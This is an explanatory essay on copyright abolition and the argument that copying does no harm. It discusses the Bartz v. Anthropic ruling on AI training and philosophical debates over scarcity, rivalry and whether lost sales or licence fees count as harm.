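# Copyright Abolition and the Claim That Copying Does No Harm, Applied to AI Training and Open-Source Software

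## What copyright controls and what abolitionists want to remove

Copyright abolition is the position that governments should repeal copyright law, which lets authors decide who may copy their works. Reform is the milder position that copyright should be shorter or cover fewer uses. The best-known argument for abolition is that copying harms nobody, because someone who copies a novel leaves the author still holding the novel. Defenders of copyright reply that authors lose sales, and that with too few sales too few books would get written. Twenty years ago the debate was mostly about people who copied songs and films to enjoy them, but it now also covers companies that copy millions of works to train AI models.

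In January or February 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, downloaded Books3, an online library of 196,640 pirated books, including Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. Anthropic then copied portions of Books3, and of two larger pirate libraries, into the text it used to train the language models behind its chatbot, Claude. Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

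According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on the training of generative AI, an author in Bartz's position must first show a US court that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of her work. If she does, the defendant needs either a licence, which is the owner's permission, or one of the exceptions in the statute. AI companies plead the exception for fair use. Her loss begins to matter to whether the copying was lawful only when the court considers that defence. Abolitionists think this order is backwards because the statute forbids the copying before the court looks for harm.

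### The rights and their limits

The owner of a US copyright has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies, prepare adaptations such as translations and film versions, and perform or display the work in public. Anyone else who does these things without the owner's permission infringes the copyright unless an exception applies.

Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or lines of code that an author chose. It does not cover ideas, facts or methods. Stanford's *Copyright Basics FAQ* gives the example of an author who spends ten years, at great expense, visiting museums and excavations for a book on Neanderthals. Once the book is out, any reader may use all of her research to write a competing book in their own words, even though the research may have taken most of her time and money. Abolitionists would also let anyone copy her sentences.

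Copyright's limits matter for AI as well. A user who writes a thriller in Bartz's genre with Claude's help has copied nothing she owns, as long as nothing in the result is traceable to her text. Her lawsuit concerned the copies Anthropic made while developing Claude.

Copyright protection begins automatically when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, so a holiday snapshot has it just as a feature film does (U.S. Copyright Office, *What is Copyright?*). The owner of a US work does have to register it before suing. *Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026) traces automatic protection to a 1976 statute that moved the country away from a system in which creators opted in by notice and registration. Lessig, a law professor and a leading critic of current copyright, thinks the change did little damage until digital technology made copying part of everything. In his example, someone uploads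 a photograph to a computer and emails it to a friend, who posts it on her blog. Each step makes copies, and each copy at least arguably falls under a statute whose drafters had commercial publishers in mind.

US copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, so a novel by a thirty-year-old who lives to eighty stays in copyright for 120 years. For works that employees make for their employers, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. The early US term was fourteen years and could be extended to twenty-eight.

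Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Courts consider the author's losses under the fourth factor. The U.S. Copyright Office divides these losses into lost sales, lost licensing fees and market dilution, the theory that AI training harms authors by flooding their market with new works that copy no protected expression. In the Bartz case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, as was scanning print copies it had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

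Copyright owners commonly exercise their rights through licences, and software licences vary widely in the conditions they set. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), is an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes the program or a modified version to pass on the same freedoms, including access to the source code. A permissive licence, such as MIT, allows almost any reuse by people who keep the copyright notice. Both are grants of permission by a copyright owner. Without copyright, nobody would need that permission or have to accept its conditions.

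### Where training makes copies

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its model weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. The weights start out random. Software breaks the training text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each a number. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". After training on enough text, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage.

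Training an AI model involves copying at nearly every stage. In the Bartz case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced each book from Anthropic's library into a working copy for the training set, then into a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then into a tokenized copy, which the company's computers copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate the total number of copies. These training copies are distinct from anything the model later outputs, and customers never read them. The judge also assumed, as the authors contended, that the finished models kept "compressed" copies of the books in their weights.

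Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data is disputed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set holds around 80,000 gigabytes of images, so the model cannot contain them all. It can still contain some of them. When given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model produced a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training data, which must have come from the weights. The Office concluded that weights count as a copy of a work when the model has memorised a substantial part of its protected expression. On that view, people who download a model could also infringe, even if they have never seen its training set.

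A speaker on a 2026 law panel described two conflicting intuitions about copying, according to the notes *Panel 6* (2026). One is that the technical act of copying is itself the infringement. The other is that copyright protects expression that reaches an audience, so a copy no human reads hardly matters. The speaker proposed treating such "nonexpressive" uses as fair use. A court that did so would allow many copies made for AI training but leave the rest of copyright in place, which is reform rather than abolition.

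### Abolitionists and reformers

The three main schools of abolitionists share a conclusion and not much else.

Kinsella, a libertarian and practising intellectual property lawyer, argues in *Against Intellectual Property After Twenty Years* (2023) that all intellectual property law should be abolished. In the 1990s he tried to find a better defence of patents and copyrights than other libertarians had, but by his own account every argument he tried was as weak as theirs. He now thinks property rights apply only to rivalrous things, those that one person's use keeps others from using, and texts are not rivalrous. How many books get written is secondary for him, because he thinks a law that takes from some people to benefit others violates rights even if it makes society richer on balance. He also thinks copyright's supporters have failed to show any such gain.

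In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), the economists Boldrin and Levine judge intellectual property almost entirely by its effect on the number of books and inventions. They observe that both sides of the public debate treat it as a necessary evil and argue about how much of it to have. They call it "an unnecessary evil" because they think creators can earn a return without a monopoly. They would keep trademarks, because someone who fakes a brand is lying about who made a product, which is different from copying it. Kinsella would abolish trademark law too and rely on contract and fraud law to deal with such lies.

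Levine said in *Economists say copyright and patent laws are killing innovation; hurting economy*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, that he and Boldrin would ideally eliminate both patent and copyright law. They don't expect this to happen soon, and propose that Congress shrink the system gradually. An abolitionist and a reformer can therefore support the same bill and disagree only about how far to go. The economist Richard Gilbert, reviewing their book in *A World Without Intellectual Property?*, agreed that the US system has many flaws. But he thought Boldrin and Levine had overlooked important functions of intellectual property and would do better to work on improvements that had some chance of adoption.

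The third school comes from cultural policy and has little faith in existing markets. Smiers and van Schijndel (2009), in *Imagine there is no copyright and no cultural conglomerates too*, want to abolish copyright and use competition law to break up the large media companies. They argue that copyright protects the investment in blockbusters and stars, whose marketing keeps thousands of other artists from being noticed. It also stops anyone but the owner from altering a work or using it to respond to it, which they regard as close to censorship. They considered reforms such as collective ownership and Creative Commons licences but judged them too timid. They admit that nobody can predict how the markets would develop, and call their work "a bit of a calculated leap in the dark". In 2025, the technology executives Jack Dorsey and Elon Musk also endorsed deleting all intellectual property law.

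Lessig wants to restore a balance between producers and users that he thinks modern law has lost, and Boldrin and Levine point out that he is often mistaken for an abolitionist. The Swedish Pirate Party went further than Lessig but still sought reform rather than abolition. Its platform would have cut commercial copyright to five years, legalised noncommercial sharing and banned digital locks on published works. Richard Stallman's *How the Swedish Pirate Party Platform Backfires on Free Software* supported those changes in general, but objected that the five-year term would hurt copyleft programs more than proprietary ones, whose makers never publish the source code. Some critics of strong copyright want Congress to leave the statute alone where AI is concerned, as McSherry and Noble (2026) argue for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Rewriting Copyright Law for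 Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.

No country has repealed copyright, so the evidence on abolition has to come from weaker substitutes, which are periods before a country had effective copyright, trades that the law barely covers, or works whose protection has run out. Almost every country has a copyright law, and most belong to the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that commits its members to protecting one another's authors. A member government that wanted to try abolition would have to leave the treaty or break it.

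### The argument in steps

The claim that copying does no harm leads to abolition by way of four steps.

1. Copying a work takes nothing from its author.
2. An act that takes nothing from anyone does no harm.
3. The law should not forbid harmless acts.
4. Any loss of incentive to create that followed repeal would be too small to justify copyright, or society could make it up in other ways.

Step 1 depends on what an author owns, so no survey or experiment can settle it. An author still has her manuscript after someone copies it, but if she also owns the right to decide who copies it, copying it without her permission violates that right.

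Most of the measurement concerns step 2. Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a copier can do that without taking anything. If he would otherwise have bought the book, the author loses a sale. Economists therefore try to estimate how many unlicensed copies replace a purchase. Courts test the same step when they make findings on the fourth fair use factor, and researchers test it when they study whether generative AI lowers the sales and earnings of the people whose work it was trained on.

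One objection to step 3 is that breaching a duty owed to someone may wrong them even if it leaves them no worse off. This is mainly a matter for moral argument, but software provides good test cases. If a programmer gives her code away under a copyleft licence and a company uses it in a closed product, ignoring the terms, she loses no sale, so any fair complaint she has is about something other than money.

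Step 4 answers the incentive argument that without copyright too few works would be made, because competition from copiers would eliminate creators' returns. Economic models show the conditions under which creators could still recover their costs despite copying, and the history of places and trades with weak copyright shows whether people kept creating. Step 4 also supports step 2, because if repeal meant fewer good books, readers would be worse off even though no single act of copying had taken anything from anybody.

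Not all abolitionists rely on the whole chain. Boldrin and Levine could give up the first three steps and lose very little, since they argue that copyright fails at its own purpose. Kinsella relies on little beyond step 1 and his theory of property, so proof that repeal would halve the number of novels would not change his position. Smiers and van Schijndel's complaint that copyright concentrates power over culture in a few companies is not part of the chain, so refuting all four steps would not answer it.

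## The argument that texts and ideas are not scarce

Abolitionists who say that copying takes nothing from an author usually add that a text is the wrong kind of thing to own. On their view, property exists because most things are scarce, and a text is not, since a million people can read the same novel at once. *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?* (Faraci, 2014) traces the idea that only scarce things can be property back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

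In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a world in which everybody already had more than enough of everything. Dividing goods up would then be pointless. If someone seized a man's coat, say, the man could pick up another just as good. Hume asked, "Why give rise to property, where there cannot possibly be any injury?" His real examples were water and air, which people need more than anything else and which nobody claims as private property. Both are finite, but Faraci takes Hume to mean that one person's breathing leaves plenty of air for everyone else. A particular lungful is rivalrous, because two people can't breathe it at once, but air as a kind of good is not.

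### Kinsella's version

*Against Intellectual Property* (Kinsella, 2001) builds a theory of property on this idea. Kinsella argues that if one person wants to plant a field and another wants to graze sheep on it, the stronger will get his way unless a rule decides between them. Property rights supply that rule. To keep the peace, they have to let everyone see who owns what, and the people they bind have to regard them as fair. Kinsella thinks the only rule that meets both conditions is that a thing belongs to the first person to occupy or use it, and after that to whoever receives it from the owner by gift or sale.

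Kinsella argues that property rules are needed only where things are scarce. If an owner could instantly conjure up a new lawnmower, he writes, taking his lawnmower would not be theft. He thinks texts are already like that lawnmower, because an author whose book is copied still has it. In *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, Kinsella (2025) restates the requirement in his own term, saying that only "conflictable" things, which two people can physically clash over, can have owners. A recipe is not conflictable, because two cooks who each have flour and eggs can bake from it at the same time.

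Kinsella rejects the objection that an author owns a text because she made it. He argues that making a thing never gives anyone ownership of it. A smith who forges a sword from his own metal owns the sword because he owned the metal. If he uses his neighbour's metal, the sword isn't his, and he may owe the neighbour damages. By the same reasoning, a novelist owns her manuscript because she owned the paper, and writing on it gives her no further rights. But the sword example shows only that making something isn't enough when somebody else owns the material. Nobody owned the words of a new novel beforehand, so Kinsella still needs a separate reason for saying that the novelist doesn't own them now, and his reason is that the words are not scarce.

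He also borrows a point from the economist Arnold Plant, who observed that copyright creates a shortage of copies where none would otherwise exist, whereas ordinary property rights respond to an existing shortage. The legal theorist Boudewijn Bouckaert concluded that a law cannot be justified by a scarcity it created.

### Faraci's three premises

Hume's passage is short, and people who rely on it seldom spell out the steps. Faraci reconstructs them as three premises:

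- P1. Property rights are legitimate only where they are necessary.
- P2. They are necessary only to prevent the injury that one person's use or possession of a thing can do to another.
- P3. Using or possessing a kind of thing can do such injury only if that kind of thing is scarce.

It follows that nobody can legitimately have property rights in things that are not scarce. Faraci takes "scarce" to mean rivalrous, and applies it to kinds of goods rather than to individual items.

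He accepts P1, at least for the sake of argument. Property rights restrict everyone except the owner, so it seems fair to ask those who want them to show a need. P1 also leaves open what the rights must be necessary for, so theorists who agree on little else can accept it.

Faraci has more trouble with P3, which ties injury to scarcity. Hume can't have meant every kind of upset by "injury". Faraci imagines Jill, a misanthrope who would suffer whenever other people had what they wanted, however plentiful goods were. Hume seems to have meant only the injury of going without something because someone else has it.

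John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, would have counted more. He held that people own themselves and therefore their labour. Someone who mixes his labour with a thing nobody owns comes to own that thing, provided he lets nothing spoil and leaves enough and as good for others. If a man has built a chair, taking it away may injure him even in a world full of identical chairs. A follower of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel could agree, because Hegel thought people need property in order to give their freedom an outward form. (Whether either theory supports authors' rights is a further matter.)

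Hume could have answered both, since he didn't believe in natural rights of this sort. But many of the libertarians who use his argument do believe in them, and Faraci thinks they have generalised too hastily. We can easily imagine someone having a special tie to something they have made, but not to one lungful of air.

Kinsella is less exposed to this than most, because he rejects Locke's first step. He says that labour is an action and that nobody can own an action. But the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester, who defends intellectual property, points out a gap in Kinsella's lawnmower example in his reply, *Against Against Intellectual Property*. Lester mentions a locket that someone gave its owner on a particular day, which a conjured duplicate could not replace. Kinsella could say that there is only one such locket, so it is scarce after all. That seems right, but it means counting individual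 objects rather than kinds.

It also shows that the examples of the chair and the locket give copyright little support. A thief who steals the chair deprives its builder of it, whereas someone who copies a novel takes no object from the novelist. Locke and Hegel may well refute P3 as a general claim about property, but a defender of copyright still has to explain what harm copying does.

P2 is harder to defend. The US Constitution lets Congress give authors and inventors exclusive rights in order to promote progress. A legislator may vote for copyright on that ground because she expects the public to get more good books, without thinking that copiers injure anyone. Hume could hardly object on principle, since he regarded property as a human convention. Faraci suspects that readers of Hume are making another hasty generalisation: because nobody can think of a good social reason for making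 air private property, they conclude that there can be no such reason for anything plentiful. But it is easy to state such a reason for books, whether or not it turns out to be true.

Kinsella defends P2 by rejecting all justifications of this kind. In the 2025 paper, he points out that surgeons could raise total welfare by taking an eye from a sighted man against his will and giving it to a blind man, and he expects most people to see that something has gone wrong. But the example is persuasive because the sighted man's right to his own eyes is beyond dispute. Readers who doubt that owning paper includes the right to print any text on it will not think the cases are alike.

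Someone who accepts these objections can either give up the claim that property presupposes scarcity or keep it and widen the meaning of "scarcity". A Hegelian, for example, might call a poem scarce if other people having it weakens what it expresses for the poet. A reviewer of Faraci's paper suggested the names "empirical scarcity" for physical shortage and "normative scarcity" for limits on access that people impose, perhaps to protect something they value. Faraci doesn't choose between the two options because he thinks both imply that physical abundance alone doesn't make it unjust to give someone exclusive rights over a thing. This conclusion removes one argument against copyright without providing an argument for it.

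### Control over other people's paper and computers

Besides the argument from scarcity, Kinsella argues that copyright takes something from everyone other than the author, because it lets her forbid them to write certain words on their own paper with their own ink. In 2025 he called this a negative servitude, the legal term for a right to stop an owner from using his property in a particular way. Homeowners in a neighbourhood often agree to such restrictions on one another's land, and Kinsella does not object to a servitude when the owner has consented.

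The owner of a printing press, however, has agreed to nothing. The author neither used the press first nor bought a share in it. The owner has not trespassed on her property, so he owes her no compensation. Kinsella concludes that the government has made her a co-owner of the press by decree. By the same reasoning, a court that ordered Anthropic to delete its pirated copy of Andrea Bartz's novel would give Bartz partial control of Anthropic's servers.

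Kinsella gives the example of a caveman, Galt-Magnon, who builds the first log cabin. If people could own ideas, Kinsella says, Galt-Magnon could stop his neighbours from building cabins on their own land with their own logs. This is an objection to patents. Copyright doesn't cover methods, and it restricts a printer much less than Galt-Magnon's right would restrict his neighbours, since a printer who may not print one novel can still print any text of his own.

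Lester replies that all ownership limits what other people may do with their own things. A farmer who owns a field can stop a neighbour from driving a tractor across it, for example, and nobody infers that the farmer owns part of the tractor. Kinsella can answer that the tractor would flatten the farmer's wheat, whereas a printed page doesn't interfere with anything the author owns. That is a fair answer, but it repeats the argument from scarcity, so the complaint about servitudes will persuade only people who already agree that the author doesn't own the text.

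Faraci argues that even if the complaint succeeds against copyright, it shows nothing about non-scarce goods in general. He imagines a machine that assembles hamburgers from atoms at no cost. Its hamburgers would be non-rivalrous, because one person could have a hamburger without keeping anyone else from having one. If the law made the inventor sole owner of the machine and everything it produced, other people could still do whatever they liked with their own kitchens. Copyright does restrict what people do with equipment they already own, but that restriction does not depend on whether texts are abundant.

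Faraci adds that the rule against owning abundant things would have odd results. Ted, whose shop sells the same sort of hamburger, would arguably stop owning his stock when the inventor switched on the machine.

An abolitionist could therefore drop the appeal to Hume and argue only that copyright interferes too much with how people use their own property. She would then have to explain why this restriction is worse than others she accepts, such as the rule against driving across a farmer's field.

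### A nineteenth-century reply

This argument long predates digital copying. William Leggett, an American newspaper editor who wrote about authors' rights in 1837, objected that property in ideas produces conflicting claims, "all equally well founded", because the same idea may enter two minds at the same moment. C4SIF's *William Leggett on Intellectual Property* (2012), a page on a website that Kinsella runs, reprints the passage. His objection applies more to patents than to copyright, because two farmers may think of the same way to dig a well, but two novelists will not separately write the same three hundred pages. If they did, neither would have copied the other.

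Lysander Spooner, an American anarchist and campaigner against slavery, wanted authors and inventors to own their ideas for ever. In *The Law of Intellectual Property* (1855), he answered the objection that many people can use an idea at once "without collision". He thought people own what they produce because otherwise they would lose the benefit of their labour, so it makes no difference how many others could share the product. If anything, he wrote, the producer's right is stronger when a thousand people can use the product, because it is worth more.

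Spooner also argued that the objection would undermine ownership of physical things, because if avoiding collisions were the only rule, people would own nothing except what they kept their hands on. Roads, canals and theatres hold many people at once. Only one person at a time can swing a hammer, but someone else could use it when the owner puts it down.

Kinsella can justify owning a hammer without much difficulty. Two people can want it at the same time, so it needs an owner, and his rule gives the owner control of it even when it is idle. The theatre is harder for anyone who relies on Hume, because a person who slips into an empty seat takes nothing from anybody. Kinsella can answer that people could still fight over the building. But then possible conflict over a thing is enough to let its owner forbid even uses that cause no conflict.

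Earlier in the book, Spooner had defined the things that can be property as those that two people cannot possess at the same time. A published poem does not meet that definition. He tried to avoid this problem by separating possession from use. He argued that an inventor can let the whole world know his idea and keep the sole right to profit from it, just as a farmer can let visitors onto his land to enjoy the view without letting them plant or harvest.

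Spooner's comparison is weaker than he thought. If the visitors harvested the wheat, the farmer would have none, but a reader who prints a poem leaves the poet just as able to print it. Spooner's case then has to rest on his claim that people have a right to the full product of their labour. A modern admirer of Spooner, writing for Liberty Fund (2016), objects, as Kinsella does, that a ban on copying restricts the use of his own brain, hand, pen and paper. He adds that if perpetual copyright had prevailed, Spooner's books would probably not be free to read online.

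### Wanting other people not to use a text

In 2015, lawyers for the rock singer Steven Tyler demanded that Donald Trump stop playing "Dream On" at his campaign rallies, although Tyler could still sing it whenever he liked. In *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, Stern (2024) uses disputes like this one to argue against the factual claim that texts and songs are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use does not leave less for others.

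Stern, a law professor, agrees with Kinsella that property law exists to settle conflicts over things, but he thinks Kinsella's side defines conflict too narrowly. Two people may want to eat the same apple, or Walt may want to build a theme park on land that Teddy, who has no plans even to visit, wants left alone. Property law has to deal with both disputes. Stern therefore treats rivalry as a clash between people's wishes about a thing, so it depends on the people as well as the thing. Ships' captains can share the beam of a lighthouse without rivalry, but a neighbour kept awake by it is in conflict with all of them.

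By this standard, texts are often rivalrous. J. D. Salinger went to court to stop the publication of his letters. Bill Watterson, who drew the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, refused to allow merchandise of his characters. Jerry Lewis tried to keep anyone from ever seeing a film in which he played a circus clown in a Nazi concentration camp. Stern leaves out wishes that are purely about money, so his case doesn't depend on lost sales.

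He grants that two violinists can play the same concerto at once but not the same violin, and he doesn't argue that intellectual property rights are good. He claims that people who call texts non-rivalrous must be assuming either that such objections are rare, which nobody has shown, or that they deserve no weight, which is a moral judgement.

An abolitionist may feel that this makes everything rivalrous. Stern's own list of inventions that some people wish had never been invented includes cargo shorts, and he accepts that any censor has a conflict, in Stern's sense, with the author of the book they want to suppress. He adds that a conflict doesn't determine whose side the law should take.

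He points out that land law protects a bare wish to exclude people all the time, even if some readers think the wish is petty. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Larissa Katz, in which an extremely thin man creeps into her bed one afternoon while she isn't using it, naps, and leaves without a trace. Most of us think the man has wronged her, and if pressed for a reason, we mention privacy or security.

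Stern suggests a rough way to measure these wishes. No publisher's offer would have persuaded Salinger to release his letters, which is some evidence that he valued secrecy more than readers valued the letters. But the result depends on who holds the right to begin with, because a writer who would turn down a million dollars for his letters may be unable to raise a million to keep them private.

Stern does leave abolitionists needing to explain why readers' wishes should override Salinger's. They may have good answers, such as freedom of speech, but those answers would have to be persuasive on their own, because the fact that two people can read a letter at once does not strengthen them.

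### Whether the right to copy is itself scarce

Some defenders of copyright concede that a text can be in many places at once but say that the right to copy it is rivalrous. Terry Hart argued on his blog, Copyhype (2012), that one person's copying of a work diminishes another person's ability to copy it. He supported this by pointing out that nobody makes infinitely many copies of anything. Even the music video for "Gangnam Style", then the most viewed on YouTube, had a little over 800 million views.

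Hart's claim is false as worded. An author can keep copying her book no matter how many times others have copied it, even if the total number of copies is finite. A commenter on the post came closer. If someone printed a million copies of a book and buried them at the bottom of the ocean, the author would be no worse off, so the limited resource must be the number of chances to sell the work to people who want it.

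Lester says that one use of a poem is to own it, which means controlling what others do with it, and that anyone who copies it without consent takes that use away. Two people cannot both have sole control of the same poem, but that is true of every exclusive privilege. If a government gave one company the sole right to sell salt, no other company could have the same right, and nobody would offer that as a reason for granting the monopoly. Kinsella notes that the US Postal Service's monopoly on first-class letters is valuable only because the government forbids competition. He says that people who argue from the creator's ownership of a text assume that texts can be owned, which is the question in dispute.

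The abolitionists are right on this point. An author's exclusive right can't be scarce until somebody has granted it, so its scarcity is no reason to grant it, and defenders of copyright need another reason. Lester also relies on the incentive argument, which doesn't depend on whether texts are scarce.

### A file and its copy

Suppose A writes a novel, keeps it as a file on her laptop and plans to sell copies for $10 each. B copies the file without her permission. The table shows how this affects her, first if B keeps his copy to himself and then if he offers free copies to everyone.

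| What A had | B keeps his copy to himself | B offers free copies |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the file | Still has it | Still has it |
| Use: reading, revising, printing | Still has it | Still has it |
| Power to sell copies | Still has it | Still has it |
| Exclusivity: being the only possible supplier | Lost | Lost |
| A price of $10 | Still has it | Perhaps lost |

Under present law A also keeps her copyright, because B has infringed it without ending it, and she can sue him. But she is no longer the only person who can supply the novel. If the government abolished copyright, being the only supplier would be the only exclusivity she ever had, and it would last only until somebody else got the file.

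Kinsella would say that A only ever owned the file and the laptop. He holds that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, which depends on what others are willing to pay. A new bakery, for example, may halve the value of the one next door without taking anything from it.

Lester thinks it is plainly false that someone in A's position has lost nothing. He compares her to an inventor whose machine turns air and light into widgets. Whenever the inventor is away, a stranger uses the machine to make widgets and gets them to market first. The inventor still has the machine and all the widgets he could want, but he built it to sell widgets. The comparison is not quite fair to Kinsella, who could condemn the stranger simply for using someone else's machine, whereas B has used nothing of A's except the words.

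Stern would want to know what A had hoped for. If A had changed her mind about selling the novel and wanted only her family to read it, the price would not matter to her, but she would still have lost something she cared about.

Copying therefore takes nothing from an author in the sense that she still has her text and can still use and sell it. B has ended A's exclusivity, but abolitionists can reply that she had no right to that advantage, and the fact that texts are not scarce doesn't settle whether she did. However, losing the price she could charge could leave A worse off regardless of what she owned.

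## Whether lost sales count as harm

Suppose B, who copied the novel from A's laptop, posts it online, and 1,000 people download it. A still sells copies for $10, and supplying one more costs her nothing. Whether B has harmed her depends on what those 1,000 people would otherwise have done.

This follows from the comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if, and only if, she would have been better off in the closest possible world where it didn't happen, meaning a world as much like ours as the change allows. Such accounts are still dominant, according to Adam Wingårdh, a critic of them whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). A could sell more books this year than last and still have been harmed, because the comparison is with what she would have sold if B had left her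 file alone.

A's loss is the number of copies, times the displacement rate (the share of unlicensed copies that replace a purchase), times the price.

| Displacement rate | Sales lost | Downloads that cost A nothing | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 1,000 | $0 |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 900 | $1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 500 | $5,000 |

If 100 of 1,000 downloads each cost A a $10 sale, she loses an average of $1 per download. The other 900 cost her nothing, because those readers would have gone without the book. Nobody can count the lost sales directly, because they never took place. Researchers have to estimate what people would have done, and their estimates vary widely.

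*Copyright Infringement and Free Bread*, a post on the Blog of the APA by the philosophy instructor Michael Voytinsky, takes its figures from a lobby group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights. The group estimated that people would have bought between 14 and 34 per cent of the films they copied illegally. Voytinsky points out that even by this estimate, most of the copying cost the studios nothing. He imagines a baker who sells a hundred loaves while two hundred people who are too poor to buy bread each take a loaf that costs him nothing. Most of us would think the baker selfish if he called them thieves. Voytinsky concludes that nothing justifies treating every copier as a criminal.

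That seems fair to the 900 downloaders who would not have bought a copy, but it is a weaker defence of B. He supplied all 1,000 copies, and if 10 per cent of them replaced sales, he cost A $1,000, even though the other downloads did no harm.

The comparative account implies that B did A no harm if C would have posted the same file an hour later, because A would have lost the same sales anyway. Philosophers call this preemption and regard it as a problem for the account, since somebody plainly cost A those sales. It matters less in a debate about repeal, where the comparison is between a world in which everyone may copy and one in which they may not.

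### The rival shop

Most abolitionists know that copying can cost authors money. In *Would the Absence of Copyright Laws Significantly Affect the Quality and Quantity*, Cole (2001), an economist who would repeal both copyright and patents, grants that copying may reduce a creator's revenue, but asks whether the creator has "lost anything to which he was entitled".

In a case like Kinsella's new bakery, suppose a second bookshop opens across the road from the first and takes a hundred customers, each of whom would have spent $10. The first owner is $1,000 worse off, as A is at a displacement rate of 10 per cent, but nobody thinks his rival owes him the money. Kinsella treats the two cases alike: "Copying and competing is not stealing or theft."

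The first shopkeeper has still been harmed in the comparative sense, and if he goes bankrupt he is as poor as if the shop had burned down. An abolitionist who relies on this example is therefore no longer claiming that copying does no harm, only that authors have no right to be spared the harm it does. This is easier to defend, but it needs an argument about what authors are entitled to.

Cole argues that creating something useful can't by itself entitle the creator to all its benefits. If it could, people would owe fees for using recipes, mathematical theorems, fashion designs, jokes and magic tricks, and perhaps for dances such as the Macarena. This is a good reply to Spooner, who thought people had a right to the full product of their labour, but a weaker one to a legislator who protects novels and not jokes because she thinks people will make up jokes without protection. Cole accepts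 that a government might restrict copying for a reason like hers. He suspects that people who talk about authors' natural rights fall back on such reasons when pressed.

A defender of copyright may say that the second bookseller pays his own rent and buys his own stock, whereas B skipped the months of work that went into the novel. This objection has some force, but the second bookseller probably saved some work too, because he learned for free from the first that the street could support a bookshop. The cases differ, if at all, because towns get bookshops without giving the first one a monopoly, and it is less certain that they would get as many novels without copyright. So the comparison with the shop leads back to the incentive argument.

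Some abolitionists and sceptics go further and call the complaint about lost revenue circular. The law professor Tom W. Bell argued on the Technology Liberation Front blog in 2007 that infringement can't exist without copyright, so the revenue authors lose to infringement can't justify having copyright. That argument works if the revenue exists only because of copyright, but some of A's revenue doesn't. Even in a country with no copyright law, A could have sold her file to a hundred people at $10 each if B had not got hold of it first. Her loss is the money those people would have paid, and we can state it without assuming that she had any right to it.

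### Unpaid licence fees

A different kind of loss does depend on the law. Suppose a linguist copies A's novel to count its adverbs and shows the text to nobody. A loses no readers, but she complains that she would have charged him $50.

*Copyright Harm, Foreseeability, and Fair Use* (Bohannan, 2007) explains why counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. A copyright owner can nearly always say that the defendant could have paid her for the use she is suing over. But if the use was fair, the defendant needed no licence, and she lost no fee she was owed. Whether she was harmed therefore depends on whether the use was fair, which depends largely on whether it harmed her.

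Bohannan draws on the law professor Wendy Gordon, who observed that the answer depends on the baseline. A is $50 worse off than if the linguist had copied the book and paid, but no worse off than if he had never come along. If the baseline for B's 1,000 downloads is that every downloader paid, A has lost $10,000 at every displacement rate in the table, including zero.

*Unbundling the “Tort” of Copyright Infringement* (Goold, 2016) shows that US courts have used both baselines. When the rap group 2 Live Crew parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court defined harm as people buying the parody instead of the original. But an appeals court found that Texaco had harmed the publishers of academic journals by photocopying articles without paying for a licence. In another case, Micro Star sold a game made from *Duke Nukem 3D* that only owners of *Duke Nukem 3D* could play. The game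 probably helped sales of the original, but the court still found harm because Micro Star had not paid to use the original.

Counting an unpaid fee as harm is no longer circular once a legislature has granted the right to charge. Since US law gives A control over film versions of her novel, a studio that films it without permission has cost her a fee. An unpaid fee can therefore help measure what an infringer owes under an existing right, but it can't be a reason for creating the right. Authors also claim lost fees for copies made to train AI, but part of their dispute with the companies is whether they have a right to those fees.

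Bohannan would count an unpaid fee as harm only if the owner was already exploiting the market for that kind of use and the defendant would more likely have paid than gone without. The second condition again makes harm depend on what the defendant would have done, so A has lost nothing if the linguist would have dropped his project rather than pay $50. Owners can satisfy the first condition more easily, since a publisher who wants to claim harm from adverb-counting can start selling licences for it.

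### If everyone copied

Calling the 900 downloaders harmless does not settle what would happen if everyone did the same. Voytinsky himself describes an extreme case in which an author sells one copy, readers make millions of copies from it, and she can no longer earn a living.

A downloader can answer that he copies only books he would otherwise go without. If everyone followed that rule, A would sell as many copies as if nobody copied. He can add that the test would also condemn borrowing from libraries or giving up novels for gardening. A would lose her living if every reader did either, and we don't blame people for these choices.

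I think this is a good defence of the individual, if he is honest with himself. But when a free copy is one click away, a reader can easily decide that he would never have paid $10, and neither A nor a court can check whether that is true.

But it is a poor defence of repeal, because repeal would give permission to the hundred people who would have bought the book as well as the 900 who wouldn't. It would also let large retailers sell their own editions openly beside A's. Displacement may therefore be much higher after abolition than the rate researchers measure while copying is illegal. Abolitionists can reply that authors would find other ways to earn money, but that is a claim about how markets would adapt, not that copying is harmless.

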